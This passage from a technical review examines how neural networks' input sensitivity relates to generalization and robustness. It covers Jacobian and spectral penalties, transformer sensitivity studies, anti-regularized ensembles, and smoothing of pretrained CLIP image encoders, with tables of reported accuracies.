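where W₁ contains the weights of the first layer, x_min is the length of the shortest training input and θ stands for all the weights. A network whose outputs change little when its weights change must therefore also change little when its inputs change, unless its first-layer weights are large. The simplest case is f = wx with w = 3 and x = 2. The derivative is 3 with respect to the input and 2 with respect to the weight, and both sides of the inequality equal 9. The reverse doesn't follow, so a network can have low input sensitivity and still be sharp.

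A measure that ranks well on average can also fail completely in some conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) examined 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues and looked for the conditions in which each did worst. Every measure had at least one set of conditions in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. Some measures were fairly robust on SVHN alone, but none were robust across both SVHN and CIFAR-10. A 2025 position paper, *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, makes a similar criticism of the field.

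### Transformers

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured a transformer's sensitivity directly instead of using the Jacobian. They added random noise to one token (an image patch or a piece of a word) at a time and recorded how often the predicted class changed. The network's sensitivity is the average of this rate over all tokens and training examples. It depends only on the predicted class, so multiplying all the logits by a positive constant doesn't change it. This avoids the Jacobian's scale problem.

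| Dataset | Transformers | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-simple 0.0014, ViT-small 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.0827, ConvMixer 0.0829, DenseNet-121 0.3673 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ViT-small 0.0098 | Convolutional network 0.0453, fully connected networks 0.0505 and 0.0559 |
| ImageNet | ViT/L-16 0.0191 | ConvNext 0.0342 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | RoBERTa 0.001 and 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | RoBERTa 0.02 and 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

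The two RoBERTa values are for networks with different attention functions. ConvMixer also divides images into patches, so patches alone can't explain the low sensitivity of the vision transformers (ViTs). The difference between transformers and LSTMs may not hold for all language tasks, since Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find it on film reviews.

Vasudeva and colleagues then tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. The transformers were more accurate than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on almost every type of corruption. Their advantage on noisy images is unsurprising because the sensitivity measure uses noise, but they also did better on several weather and digital effects. Architecture could still cause both low sensitivity and high accuracy. To address this, Vasudeva and colleagues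 also trained a transformer to be less sensitive, which further improved its accuracy on various corruptions.

In their experiment on modular addition, sensitivity fell before test accuracy rose. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b modulo 113. Networks often fit the training data for this task long before they generalize, a delay known as grokking. Training accuracy levelled off by epoch 500, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800. Sensitivity began to fall smoothly at around epoch 3,000, while the size of the weights stayed flat from then until test accuracy rose. Within this run, falling sensitivity was an early sign of better generalization, which training accuracy could not provide. It was an imperfect guide, since sensitivity briefly rose again after the network had generalized.

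A network can also have low sensitivity on its training data and fail completely when the data shift. Vasudeva and colleagues built sequences in which a network could predict the label either from a rare type of token or from the majority among common tokens. In one version, the rare-token rule had a sensitivity of 0 and the majority rule had a sensitivity of 0.29. A small attention network learned the rare-token rule, and its accuracy fell to 0% on test sequences where the rare tokens indicated the wrong label. In another version, the majority rule was less sensitive, and the network learned that rule and kept its high accuracy on the altered sequences.

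### Comparing different tasks

Vasudeva and colleagues used noise with a variance of 1 on CIFAR-10, 5 on Fashion-MNIST and 15 on ImageNet, so the sensitivity values in the table should be compared only within the same dataset. The Jacobian norm is also hard to compare across datasets because it depends on the scale of the inputs and the number of classes.

The correct functions for different tasks also differ in sensitivity. Novak and colleagues think their correlation reflects a property of natural images, whose class rarely changes after a small disturbance, and they warn against assuming the same for tasks such as weather forecasting. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, also say that a bias toward low sensitivity need not always help on real data. Transformers can learn some highly sensitive functions very well. *Learning Moderately Input-Sensitive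 Functions* (2025) cites Lample and Charton's transformers, which solved integrals more accurately than established software such as Mathematica. Low sensitivity would be a bad sign in a network meant to solve integrals.

Low sensitivity may not predict accuracy when inputs are noisy, even within one task. Suppose the correct rule outputs 1 only when three bits are all 1, all eight inputs are equally common, and each bit has a 25% chance of flipping before the network sees it. An observed 111 comes from a true 111 only 0.75³ = 42% of the time, so the best prediction from noisy inputs is always 0. This constant function has zero sensitivity, but it is wrong about 111 without noise. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that, for random functions of a few bits, the best rule for noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the true rule. Transformers trained on such data generally failed to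 learn the true rule because their bias favoured the less sensitive one. LSTMs also failed, but because they overfitted.

The kind of sensitivity also matters. The function that copies the first bit of a long string has very low average sensitivity, because only one bit affects the output, but flipping that bit changes the output on every string. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that for long enough inputs, random transformers almost never compute functions that are sensitive at every input, as this one is. According to the theory, transformers should be effectively unable to learn to copy the first bit, but in the paper's experiments they learned it at practical input lengths.

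## Penalties that lower or raise input sensitivity

Networks with low input sensitivity are often more accurate, but that correlation doesn't show whether changing a network's sensitivity changes its accuracy. Researchers can test this by adding a term to the loss that penalizes sensitivity. Many groups have tried to lower sensitivity this way. Far fewer have tried to raise it, partly because simply reversing the penalty doesn't work.

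### Adding the Jacobian to the loss

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, minimize

L = L_train + (λ/2) × average of ‖J(x)‖_F²,

where L_train is the ordinary training loss, J(x) is the Jacobian of the logits at a training input x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers the current batch. In a linear model the Jacobian is simply the weight matrix, so the penalty is the same as weight decay. In a deeper network it depends on how all the layers act together at each input.

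Training with this loss requires differentiating twice, first with respect to the inputs to get the Jacobian, then with respect to the weights to get the training step. Drucker and LeCun introduced the idea in 1991 under the name double backpropagation. They penalized the gradient of the loss itself, which is cheaper because the loss is a single number. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, show that with cross-entropy this gradient equals

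∂L_train/∂x = J(x)ᵀ(p − y),

where p contains the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. As the network becomes confident in the correct label, p − y shrinks and the penalty fades, however steep the logits are. Take a two-class network whose logits favour the correct class by 2. Tripling the logits multiplies ‖J‖_F² by nine but divides the squared loss gradient by about 260. Varga and colleagues suspect that this fading is why double backpropagation needs careful tuning.

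Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. A random projection needs only one. The experimenter draws a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, combines the logits z into the single number v·z, and differentiates it with respect to the input. The result is vJ, and with C classes

‖J‖_F² = C × average of ‖vJ‖² over random v.

For example, if a two-class Jacobian has perpendicular rows of lengths 3 and 1, its squared norm is 10. A single draw can give any estimate from 2 to 18, with an average of 10. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of one draw, divided by the squared mean, is at most 2(C − 1)/(C + 2), where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, the typical error is therefore at most 122% for one image, and about 12% for a batch of 100 images with similar norms. One draw per image gave almost the same test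 accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small network on MNIST, and about twice as long for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalize the weights instead, by adding (λ/2) Σ σ(W_ℓ)² to the loss, where σ(W_ℓ) is the spectral norm of layer ℓ's weight matrix. To estimate it, they multiply a random vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most. Because the weights change little between training steps, they reuse the vector and do only one such round per step. Unlike weight decay, which shrinks a matrix in every direction, this penalty acts only on the direction of greatest stretch.

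The product of the spectral norms puts an upper bound on a ReLU network's sensitivity at every input, including inputs outside the training set. But Khromov and Singh's comparison showed that this bound can be very loose, so a smaller product need not mean much lower sensitivity on real images.

A Jacobian penalty has the opposite weakness, because it acts only at the training inputs. A large network could satisfy it with a staircase function that is flat at every training point and jumps in between. Varga and colleagues tested this with 100 noisy samples of sin(5x). As they raised the penalty, the learned function became smoother between the samples as well as at them. To check that the network could represent a staircase, they added a copy of each sample 0.001 away, with the same output, and the network fitted the resulting flat steps. They conclude that the optimizer, not a lack of capacity,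 keeps the network away from such solutions.

### Accuracy on familiar data

The gains from Jacobian penalties are largest when training data are scarce. With 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, Varga and colleagues raised a residual network's test accuracy from 55.6% to 59.2% with the random-projection penalty and to 57.5% with double backpropagation. With 2,000 MNIST images and dropout, which switches off random units during training, accuracy rose from 97.3% to 97.7% with the first penalty and to 98.0% with the second. The benefit on MNIST shrank with more data but was still visible at 20,000 images.

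On the full CIFAR-10 training set with augmentation, the gains nearly disappeared. The network scored 93.7% without a penalty, at best 94.1% with double backpropagation, and at best 93.7% with the random projection. Stronger settings of the random projection lowered accuracy to as little as 92.5%. Varga and colleagues ran each setting only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

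Hoffman and colleagues found a similar dependence on the amount of data, using convolutional networks and a fixed strength of λ = 0.01. The table gives their test accuracies.

| Training images per class | MNIST, no penalty | MNIST, Jacobian penalty | CIFAR-10, no penalty | CIFAR-10, Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.2% | 49.3% | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 67.0% | 68.2% | 15.5% | 18.3% |
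| 10 | 83.3% | 84.5% | 20.5% | 23.7% |
| 30 | 90.4% | 91.3% | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| All | 98.9% | 99.0% | 76.8% | 75.4% |

With all the training data, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm, the measure of input sensitivity, roughly 30-fold, from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST and from 115 to 4.0 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy did not change on MNIST but fell by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10. Hoffman and colleagues chose the penalty weight λ on MNIST and did not tune it for CIFAR-10, so a weaker penalty might have avoided the loss. Some of the drop in the norm may also reflect smaller logits.

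Dropout, by contrast, raised the same CIFAR-10 network's Jacobian norm from 115 to 184 and its accuracy from 76.8% to 80.7%, the highest accuracy in the comparison. The higher norm may partly reflect larger logits, but the result shows that a training method can improve accuracy without lowering the Jacobian norm.

Yoshida and Miyato report larger gains from the spectral penalty on full datasets. They trained with batches of 64 and 4,096 images, because models trained with large batches often generalize worse.

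| Network and dataset | Batch size | No penalty | Weight decay | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| VGGNet, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6% | 67.2% | 66.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7% | 61.8% | 64.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 70.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9% | 67.1% | 69.7% |
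| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 69.7% |

The spectral penalty beat no penalty in all eight comparisons, by 0.6 to 5.8 points. With large batches it also beat weight decay every time, but with small batches weight decay was slightly better on CIFAR-100. Yoshida and Miyato don't report how much the results varied across repeated runs.

Yoshida and Miyato attribute the spectral penalty's gains to lower sensitivity on test data. During training, the gradient of the loss with respect to test images grew together with the generalization gap, while the same gradient on training images shrank. But the factor p − y makes this gradient large wherever the network is confidently wrong, so a network that makes more errors on test images will tend to have a larger loss gradient there, even if its logits are no more sensitive to the input. They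 also found that the networks trained with the spectral penalty generalized best despite being in the sharpest minima, so flatness can't explain the penalty's success.

### When the penalty is too strong

A constant function has a Jacobian of zero, so a strong enough penalty makes a constant cheaper than a correct answer. The simplest case is a linear model f(x) = wx for data that follow y = x, with inputs of variance 1. Minimizing ½(w − 1)² + (λ/2)w² gives

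w = 1/(1 + λ).

With λ = 0.01 the slope is 0.99 and the fit is nearly perfect. With λ = 1 the slope is only 0.5, and with λ = 10 it is 0.09. The network then underfits, meaning it no longer matches even its training data.

In the sine experiment by Varga and colleagues, a penalty of 0.03 cut the squared error on new points to a tenth of what it was without a penalty, while a penalty of 0.3 multiplied that baseline error by 4.5 and one of 10 multiplied it by about 120. On MNIST, accuracy rose with the strength of double backpropagation up to about 20 and then collapsed. The collapse occurred at about the same strength whatever the amount of weight decay, although in other MNIST runs a strength of 50 worked best.

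Moderate penalties are more informative about which zero-error functions generalize best, because they leave the network able to fit its training data.

### Noise, attacks and other datasets

Lower sensitivity has a clearer effect on robustness. Hoffman and colleagues trained networks on clean MNIST images and tested them on images with random noise, where the Jacobian penalty protected accuracy better than weight decay or dropout. They also tested the networks with adversarial attacks, which search for small pixel changes that make the network misclassify an image. The penalty helped more than adversarial training, which trains the network on images altered by a simple attack. These tests measure changed predictions, so smaller logits can't explain the improvement under random noise.

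Stronger penalties generally made the networks more robust and less accurate on clean images. Hoffman and colleagues could typically double the size of the pixel change needed to fool a network before clean accuracy fell much. In preliminary ImageNet runs, the penalty helped against attacks but made no visible difference under random noise. The link between simplicity and robustness may differ in pretrained networks. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, a 2025 study of fine-tuned versions of the image-and-text model CLIP, found that the more complex versions resisted attacks better.

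Low sensitivity to small pixel changes does not guarantee accuracy on images from another source. Hoffman and colleagues tested their networks trained on MNIST on USPS, another set of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 80.4% without a penalty, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty and 83.3% with weight decay. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two overlap. Accuracy was 85.7% with weight decay, dropout and the Jacobian penalty combined.

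A uniform penalty applies equally to spurious and useful features, so *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) instead penalizes mainly the dimensions of the network's internal representation of an image that align with the spurious feature. The penalty's strength grows with the square of a setting α, and α = 0 gives ordinary training. In a synthetic linear task in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), stronger regularization raised both in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy and reduced sensitivity to spurious features. But when the data was noisy, larger training sets gave lower out-of-distribution accuracy at every regularization strength.

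### A comparison from 2026

Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, compared several penalties in 960 runs on eight datasets of images, text, tables and heart signals. The networks were fully connected, with two or three hidden layers. DREG penalizes the squared Jacobian norm of each layer separately,

(1/L) Σ_ℓ Σ_i φ′(z_i)² ‖W_i‖²,

where L is the number of layers, φ′(z_i) is the slope of unit i's activation function at its current input, and W_i contains that unit's incoming weights. This costs less than the full Jacobian because it needs no extra backward pass to the input. Hoffman and colleagues had warned that penalizing layers separately constrains a network more than penalizing the whole, and cited reports that it reduces clean accuracy.

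Martnishn found small accuracy gains rather than such a reduction. Average accuracy was 76.27% without a penalty, 76.36% with double backpropagation, 76.43% with spectral normalization (which constrains each layer's spectral norm directly) and 76.70% with DREG. Dropout reached 76.55%, and DREG's advantage over it was not statistically significant.

DREG's largest advantage over the average of the alternatives, 1.3 points, came on 3,500 MNIST images with 40% of the labels corrupted. On the heart signals, with 87,553 training examples, its advantage was less than 0.1 points. This fits the earlier finding that penalties help most when data are scarce, but DREG had no advantage on a dataset of only 5,600 reviews. Martnishn used the same penalty strength everywhere and did not report how much each penalty changed the complexity of the trained functions.

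### Reversing the sign

The obvious way to raise sensitivity is to subtract the penalty from the loss:

L = L_train − (λ/2) × average of ‖J(x)‖_F².

Unlike the ordinary penalty, which can't fall below zero, this reward has no upper limit. Suppose the training inputs are whole numbers and the network already fits them. Adding A·sin(πx) to the network's output leaves the training outputs unchanged, because the wave is zero at every whole number, but it changes the slope at each one by πA, up or down. For large A, the reward grows as A² while the training loss stays the same, so the objective has no minimum.

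With cross-entropy, once the network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its logits increases the reward for input sensitivity without making the function more complex, and also lowers the training loss.

The experimenter can solve the first problem with a cap, either by stopping the reward at a chosen gradient norm or by penalizing any distance from that norm. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) takes the second approach in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another, the critic, scores them. Its penalty pulls the critic's gradient norm towards 1 from above and below. A version that penalizes only norms above 1 did slightly worse on a measure of image quality, but the difference was not statistically significant. The two-sided penalty shows that training can push small gradients up without the objective diverging, though a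 critic's scores don't measure classification accuracy. For a classifier, the cap would also have to apply to a measure that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

Another option is to apply the reward only while the training loss is below a threshold. This prevents training from worsening the fit to increase the reward. The threshold does not always limit the reward, because a wave that is zero at every training point never raises the training loss.

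### Rewarding large weights

de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification*, use a threshold of this kind, but reward large weights instead of large gradients. Each network in the ensemble minimizes

L_train − λ × (1/d) Σ log(θ_k²),

where θ_k are its d weights. The factor λ is 1 when the training loss is at or below the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The push on each weight is proportional to 1/θ_k, so small weights grow fastest. When de Mathelin and colleagues left the reward on permanently, the training loss exploded.

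They want the networks to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so that disagreement can serve as a warning. For linear networks, they derive how much each weight varies across the ensemble:

variance of θ_k = max(c/s_k² − θ*_k², 0),

where s_k² is the mean squared value of feature k in the training data, θ*_k is the correct weight, and c is a constant that grows with the threshold. If c = 0.01 and the correct weights are zero, a feature with s_k² = 1 gets a weight variance of 0.01, while one with s_k² = 0.01 gets a variance of 1. Large weights therefore collect where the training data hardly vary. As s_k² approaches zero, the variance grows without limit, so the threshold restrains only those weights that affect the training loss.

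The main experiment involved counting vehicles in traffic-camera images. Each ensemble had five fully connected networks with three hidden layers, which took features from a pretrained ResNet50 as input. The threshold was 1.25 times the validation loss of an ordinary ensemble. The shifted images came from other cameras, showed a bus blocking much of the view, or were blurred by water drops. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (lower is better), a loss that depends on both the prediction and its stated uncertainty.

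| Shift | Familiar images, ordinary ensemble | Familiar images, large weights | Shifted images, ordinary ensemble | Shifted images, large weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other cameras | 1.03 | 1.18 | 6.04 | 3.64 |
| Bus in view | 0.89 | 1.06 | 3.66 | 2.99 |
| Water drops | 1.25 | 1.27 | 2.25 | 2.33 |

Rewarding large weights slightly raised the loss on familiar images and greatly reduced it for two of the shifts. But a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better counts, because the ensemble can reduce its loss by predicting more uncertainty while making the same errors. For a normally distributed prediction with standard deviation s and an error of e, the loss is log s + e²/(2s²), apart from a constant. If the count is wrong by 3, the loss is 4.5 with s = 1 and 1.6 with s = 3.

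In the classification tests, the method failed at first because softmax turned the large outputs into confident predictions, so de Mathelin and colleagues removed softmax and trained with a squared error. In-distribution accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 87.2%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary squared-error ensemble. On CIFAR-10, where they replaced only the last layer of a pretrained network, it was 91.8% with the reward and 91.7% without it.

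The test on unfamiliar images measured only how well the ensemble's uncertainty separated them from familiar ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST digits, the score was 62.7 for a standard ensemble, 93.0 after the change to squared error and 97.4 with large weights, so most of the improvement came from the change of loss. Accuracy on the digits can't be measured because a digit has no correct clothing label.

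De Mathelin and colleagues also did not measure input sensitivity or function complexity, and large weights do not guarantee that either is high. The small accuracy loss on Fashion-MNIST is therefore only indirect evidence about complex functions.

### What the missing tests leave open

Direct tests of raised input sensitivity appear to be rare. A suitable experiment would increase a scale-free measure of sensitivity in steps, keep training error at zero, and report both in-distribution and OOD accuracy. Related experiments have targeted something other than input sensitivity. *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and Hu, 2022) also tried negative penalties, but on the gradient with respect to the weights, which concerns the sharpness of the minimum. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) rewards differences between models, which can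 push some of them toward more complex functions but doesn't reward complexity itself. The poisoned loss used by Huang and colleagues produced intricate boundaries and very low accuracy, but it directly rewarded wrong answers.

The effect of raising sensitivity can't be inferred from the benefits of lowering it. If test error is lowest at some intermediate sensitivity, as the U-shaped curve found by Dherin and colleagues suggests, the effect of raising sensitivity depends on whether ordinary training ends above or below that level. This seems to vary with the amount of data. Hoffman and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.4 points with 30 images per class but lowered it by 1.4 points with the full training set. If raising sensitivity has the opposite effect, it would harm the network trained on 30 images per class and help the one trained on the full set, but neither prediction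 has direct experimental support here.

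## Adjusting the simplicity of pretrained image models

The networks in the earlier experiments mostly started from random weights and trained on small datasets. In practice, developers often start from a large pretrained model, which has already learned from a huge collection of images. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, changed the simplicity of such models and measured the effect on accuracy.

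Chang and colleagues used CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers. To classify a picture, CLIP compares the picture's list with the lists for sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot use because it needs no training on the task. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained the image encoder and a linear classifier for ten more passes over a specific dataset. They tested the convolutional image encoders ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

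### Two controls

In the ResNets, Chang and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoothed version that Hu and Balestriero (2025), in *Curvature Tuning*, had designed for pretrained networks:

f(x) = ½ · x · σ(βx/(1 − β)) + ½ · (1 − β) · ln(1 + e^(x/(1 − β))),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The first half lies slightly below ReLU and the second slightly above. Hu and Balestriero average them because either alone would shift the outputs of every layer, and the pretrained weights could not compensate without more training.

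As β approaches 1, the activation function becomes ordinary ReLU. Smaller values round off the corner at zero, where the second derivative is (2β + 1)/(8(1 − β)). This is 3.5 at β = 0.9 and 1.0 at β = 0.7. Since β can't exceed 1, adjusting it can only make a ResNet simpler.

The vision transformer uses GELU, so the smoothed ReLU does not apply. Chang and colleagues instead multiplied the learned constant in each layer normalization by a factor ranging from 0.9 to 1.5. A factor above 1 enlarges the signals that enter the next part of the network, and Teney and colleagues had found that larger signals raise complexity in small networks. Using a factor above 1 is the study's only intervention that raises complexity.

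### A ratio in place of total variation

Chang and colleagues object to measuring complexity by how much a function's output changes, which Teney and colleagues do using total variation. A simple function with large outputs can change as much as a complex one. The line 10x and the wave ½ sin(10πx), which completes five cycles, both have a total variation of 10 between x = 0 and x = 1. Shrinking the wave to a tenth of its height lowers its total variation to 1 without making it any more regular. The Jacobian norm has the same problem because it changes with the scale of the logits.

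Their replacement compares a network's sensitivity to different image frequencies. Low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The measurement has four steps:

1. Take two images from different classes and split each into a low band (up to 25% of the maximum frequency), a middle band and a high band (above 80%).
2. Gradually move one band from the first image towards the second, leaving the other bands of the first image unchanged.
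3. Add up the absolute changes in the logit along the way and divide by the distance between the two images in that band.
4. Average over 2,000 image pairs, then divide the low-band result by the high-band result.

A higher ratio is meant to indicate a stronger simplicity bias. Multiplying all logits by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The table shows the values for ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10.

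| Scale factor | Low-frequency sensitivity | High-frequency sensitivity | Ratio | Total variation measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.55 | 0.77 | 3.31 | 0.32 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 2.64 | 0.83 | 3.18 | 0.32 |
| 1.1 | 2.61 | 0.88 | 2.97 | 0.31 |
| 1.2 | 2.60 | 0.94 | 2.77 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 3.11 | 1.18 | 2.64 | 0.28 |

The ratio falls steadily as the factor rises, while the measure based on total variation has no steady trend. In ResNet-50, smoothing raised the ratio from 1.59 at β = 1 to 2.42 at β = 0.6. In ResNet-101, the ratio rose from 0.57 to 1.34, with a dip at β = 0.8 that Chang and colleagues attribute to numerical instability.

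The ratio solves the scale problem but doesn't measure how irregular a function is. A network that added up fine differences between neighbouring pixels would be linear, and therefore very regular, yet it would count as extremely complex by this ratio because it ignores low frequencies. Chang and colleagues argue that using fine detail in natural images requires a rapidly varying function. That may often be true, but they do not compare the ratio with Fourier or LZ complexity on networks small enough for both kinds of measurement.

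### Zero-shot accuracy

Chang and colleagues first smoothed the two ResNets without further training and tested them on eight datasets. Accuracy was higher at the best β than at β = 1 in 12 of the 16 cases, by less than one percentage point in nine of them. The largest gains were for ResNet-101 on PatchCamelyon, a set of tissue images (56.1% to 61.5%), and for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 (70.4% to 73.5%).

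This comparison can't show a loss, because the best setting may be β = 1, and it tests only added simplicity. The gains did not always come from better use of low frequencies. ResNet-50 gained 7.1 points on CIFAR-10 images containing only the low band, but in ResNet-101, smoothing on average slightly lowered accuracy on low-band images and made the middle and high bands contribute more.

### Accuracy after fine-tuning

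Chang and colleagues used CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 as shifted data. Both are newer collections of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned on iWildCam, a set of animal pictures taken by automatic cameras, and tested on familiar and shifted data. The iWildCam results are F1 scores, which combine missed animals and false identifications. The last column gives average accuracy on nine types of corruption from CIFAR-10-C. All values are percentages.

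| Network and setting | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | iWildCam, familiar | iWildCam, shifted | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, β = 1 | 96.01 | 90.20 | 86.00 | 42.47 | 27.41 | 79.70 |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.9 | 96.23 | 90.90 | 86.00 | 46.20 | 27.01 | 79.45 |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.8 | 96.36 | 91.35 | 87.65 | 44.95 | 28.02 | 81.25 |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.7 | 96.69 | 92.30 | 87.15 | – | – | 78.63 |
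| ResNet-50, β = 0.6 | 96.58 | 91.15 | 87.40 | – | – | – |
| ResNet-101, β = 1 | 96.87 | 91.60 | 86.90 | 44.39 | 27.47 | 84.20 |
| ResNet-101, β = 0.9 | 97.15 | 91.70 | 87.00 | 48.02 | 30.93 | 84.96 |
| ResNet-101, β = 0.8 | 97.38 | 92.60 | 87.60 | 47.49 | 27.84 | 85.65 |
| ResNet-101, β = 0.7 | 97.02 | 92.30 | 88.70 | – | – | 83.72 |
| ResNet-101, β = 0.6 | 97.03 | 92.40 | 87.65 | – | – | – |
| ViT-B/16, factor 0.9 | 98.04 | 94.70 | 89.25 | 44.29 | 26.63 | 90.46 |
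| ViT-B/16, factor 1 | 98.12 | 93.90 | 89.05 | 45.84 | 24.70 | 91.35 |
| ViT-B/16, factor 1.1 | 97.99 | 93.90 | 88.90 | 46.90 | 26.55 | – |
| ViT-B/16, factor 1.2 | 97.85 | 93.90 | 89.30 | 45.28 | 26.63 | 90.85 |
| ViT-B/16, factor 1.5 | 97.74 | – | – | – | – | 90.34 |

Raising the transformer's complexity lowered its accuracy very little on familiar images. At a factor of 1.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.38 points, or 38 more errors among 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, factors of 1.1 and 1.2 changed accuracy by at most 0.25 points, or five of the 2,000 test images in each set.

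The factor of 1.5 reduced accuracy on corrupted images by 1.0 point on average. Nearly half of this drop came from shot noise, the graininess of photographs taken in dim light, where accuracy fell from 72.4% to 68.2%. But making the transformer simpler, with a factor of 0.9, reduced accuracy on shot noise even more, to 63.1%. On the other eight corruptions, the factor of 1.5 reduced accuracy by about 0.6 points on average, while the factor of 0.9 caused no average loss.

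On iWildCam, moderately higher complexity went with better scores. The factor of 1.1 added 1.1 points on familiar data and 1.9 on shifted data. Chang and colleagues nevertheless list this result among the gains from a stronger simplicity bias, though they suggest elsewhere that iWildCam needs more fine detail than the tiny CIFAR-10 images. The scores on shifted data do not clearly support either reading. The factors of 0.9 and 1.2 both gave 26.63, compared with 24.70 for the unchanged network. The unchanged network may have had an unlucky run, since lower and higher complexity gave the same improvement over it.

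The ResNet results on CIFAR-10 are more consistent. Across both networks and the three test sets, smoothing raised accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons and left it unchanged in one. But all the comparisons for each network use the same run at β = 1, so if that run was poor, it could produce the whole pattern for that network. Chang and colleagues averaged their sensitivity measurements over three runs, but they report no repeated training runs or error bars for accuracy, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

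The settings also cover a narrow range. The factor of 1.5 lowers the transformer's ratio by only 17%, whereas the unchanged transformer's ratio is twice that of ResNet-50 and more than five times that of ResNet-101. A small accuracy loss after such a small change is weak evidence of how much a far more complex transformer would lose.

Chang and colleagues set the factor themselves, so any reliable difference in accuracy would be an effect of changing it, but complexity would not necessarily be the cause. The pretrained weights were trained on signals of a certain size, and enlarging those signals in every layer may damage useful features that ten passes of fine-tuning can't fully restore. The comparison between architectures also counts against a simple link between complexity and lower accuracy. ResNet-101 has about a third of ResNet-50's ratio, which should make it the more complex network,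 but it is more accurate on CIFAR-10, both shifted test sets and the corrupted images.

### Direct attacks

Chang and colleagues found much larger differences under adversarial attacks. Four of their five attacks use the gradient of the loss to change each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. FGSM takes one step, BIM and PGD take several smaller ones, and MI-FGSM adds momentum. The fifth, Pixle, rearranges pixels and needs only the network's output scores. The table gives percent accuracy on 5,000 attacked images.

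| Network and setting | PGD | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM | Pixle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, β = 1 | 41.21 | 53.90 | 88.29 | 27.52 | 15.56 |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.9 | 40.68 | 52.34 | 86.77 | 23.23 | 17.78 |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.8 | 28.07 | 50.13 | 86.97 | 20.90 | 12.83 |
| ResNet-50, β = 0.7 | 26.59 | 49.28 | 86.32 | 17.74 | 3.64 |
| ResNet-101, β = 1 | 33.94 | 55.96 | 90.26 | 29.50 | 17.88 |
| ResNet-101, β = 0.9 | 35.51 | 58.38 | 91.52 | 30.12 | 15.20 |
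| ResNet-101, β = 0.8 | 22.43 | 52.22 | 87.58 | 19.82 | 18.13 |
| ResNet-101, β = 0.7 | 22.68 | 52.73 | 86.37 | 18.00 | 12.18 |
| ViT-B/16, factor 0.9 | 17.33 | 46.24 | 80.40 | 13.47 | 90.61 |
| ViT-B/16, factor 1 | 21.72 | 49.43 | 83.17 | 16.71 | 92.59 |
| ViT-B/16, factor 1.2 | 22.62 | 44.31 | 85.59 | 15.31 | 91.52 |
| ViT-B/16, factor 1.5 | 32.54 | 50.81 | 87.54 | 20.94 | 90.57 |

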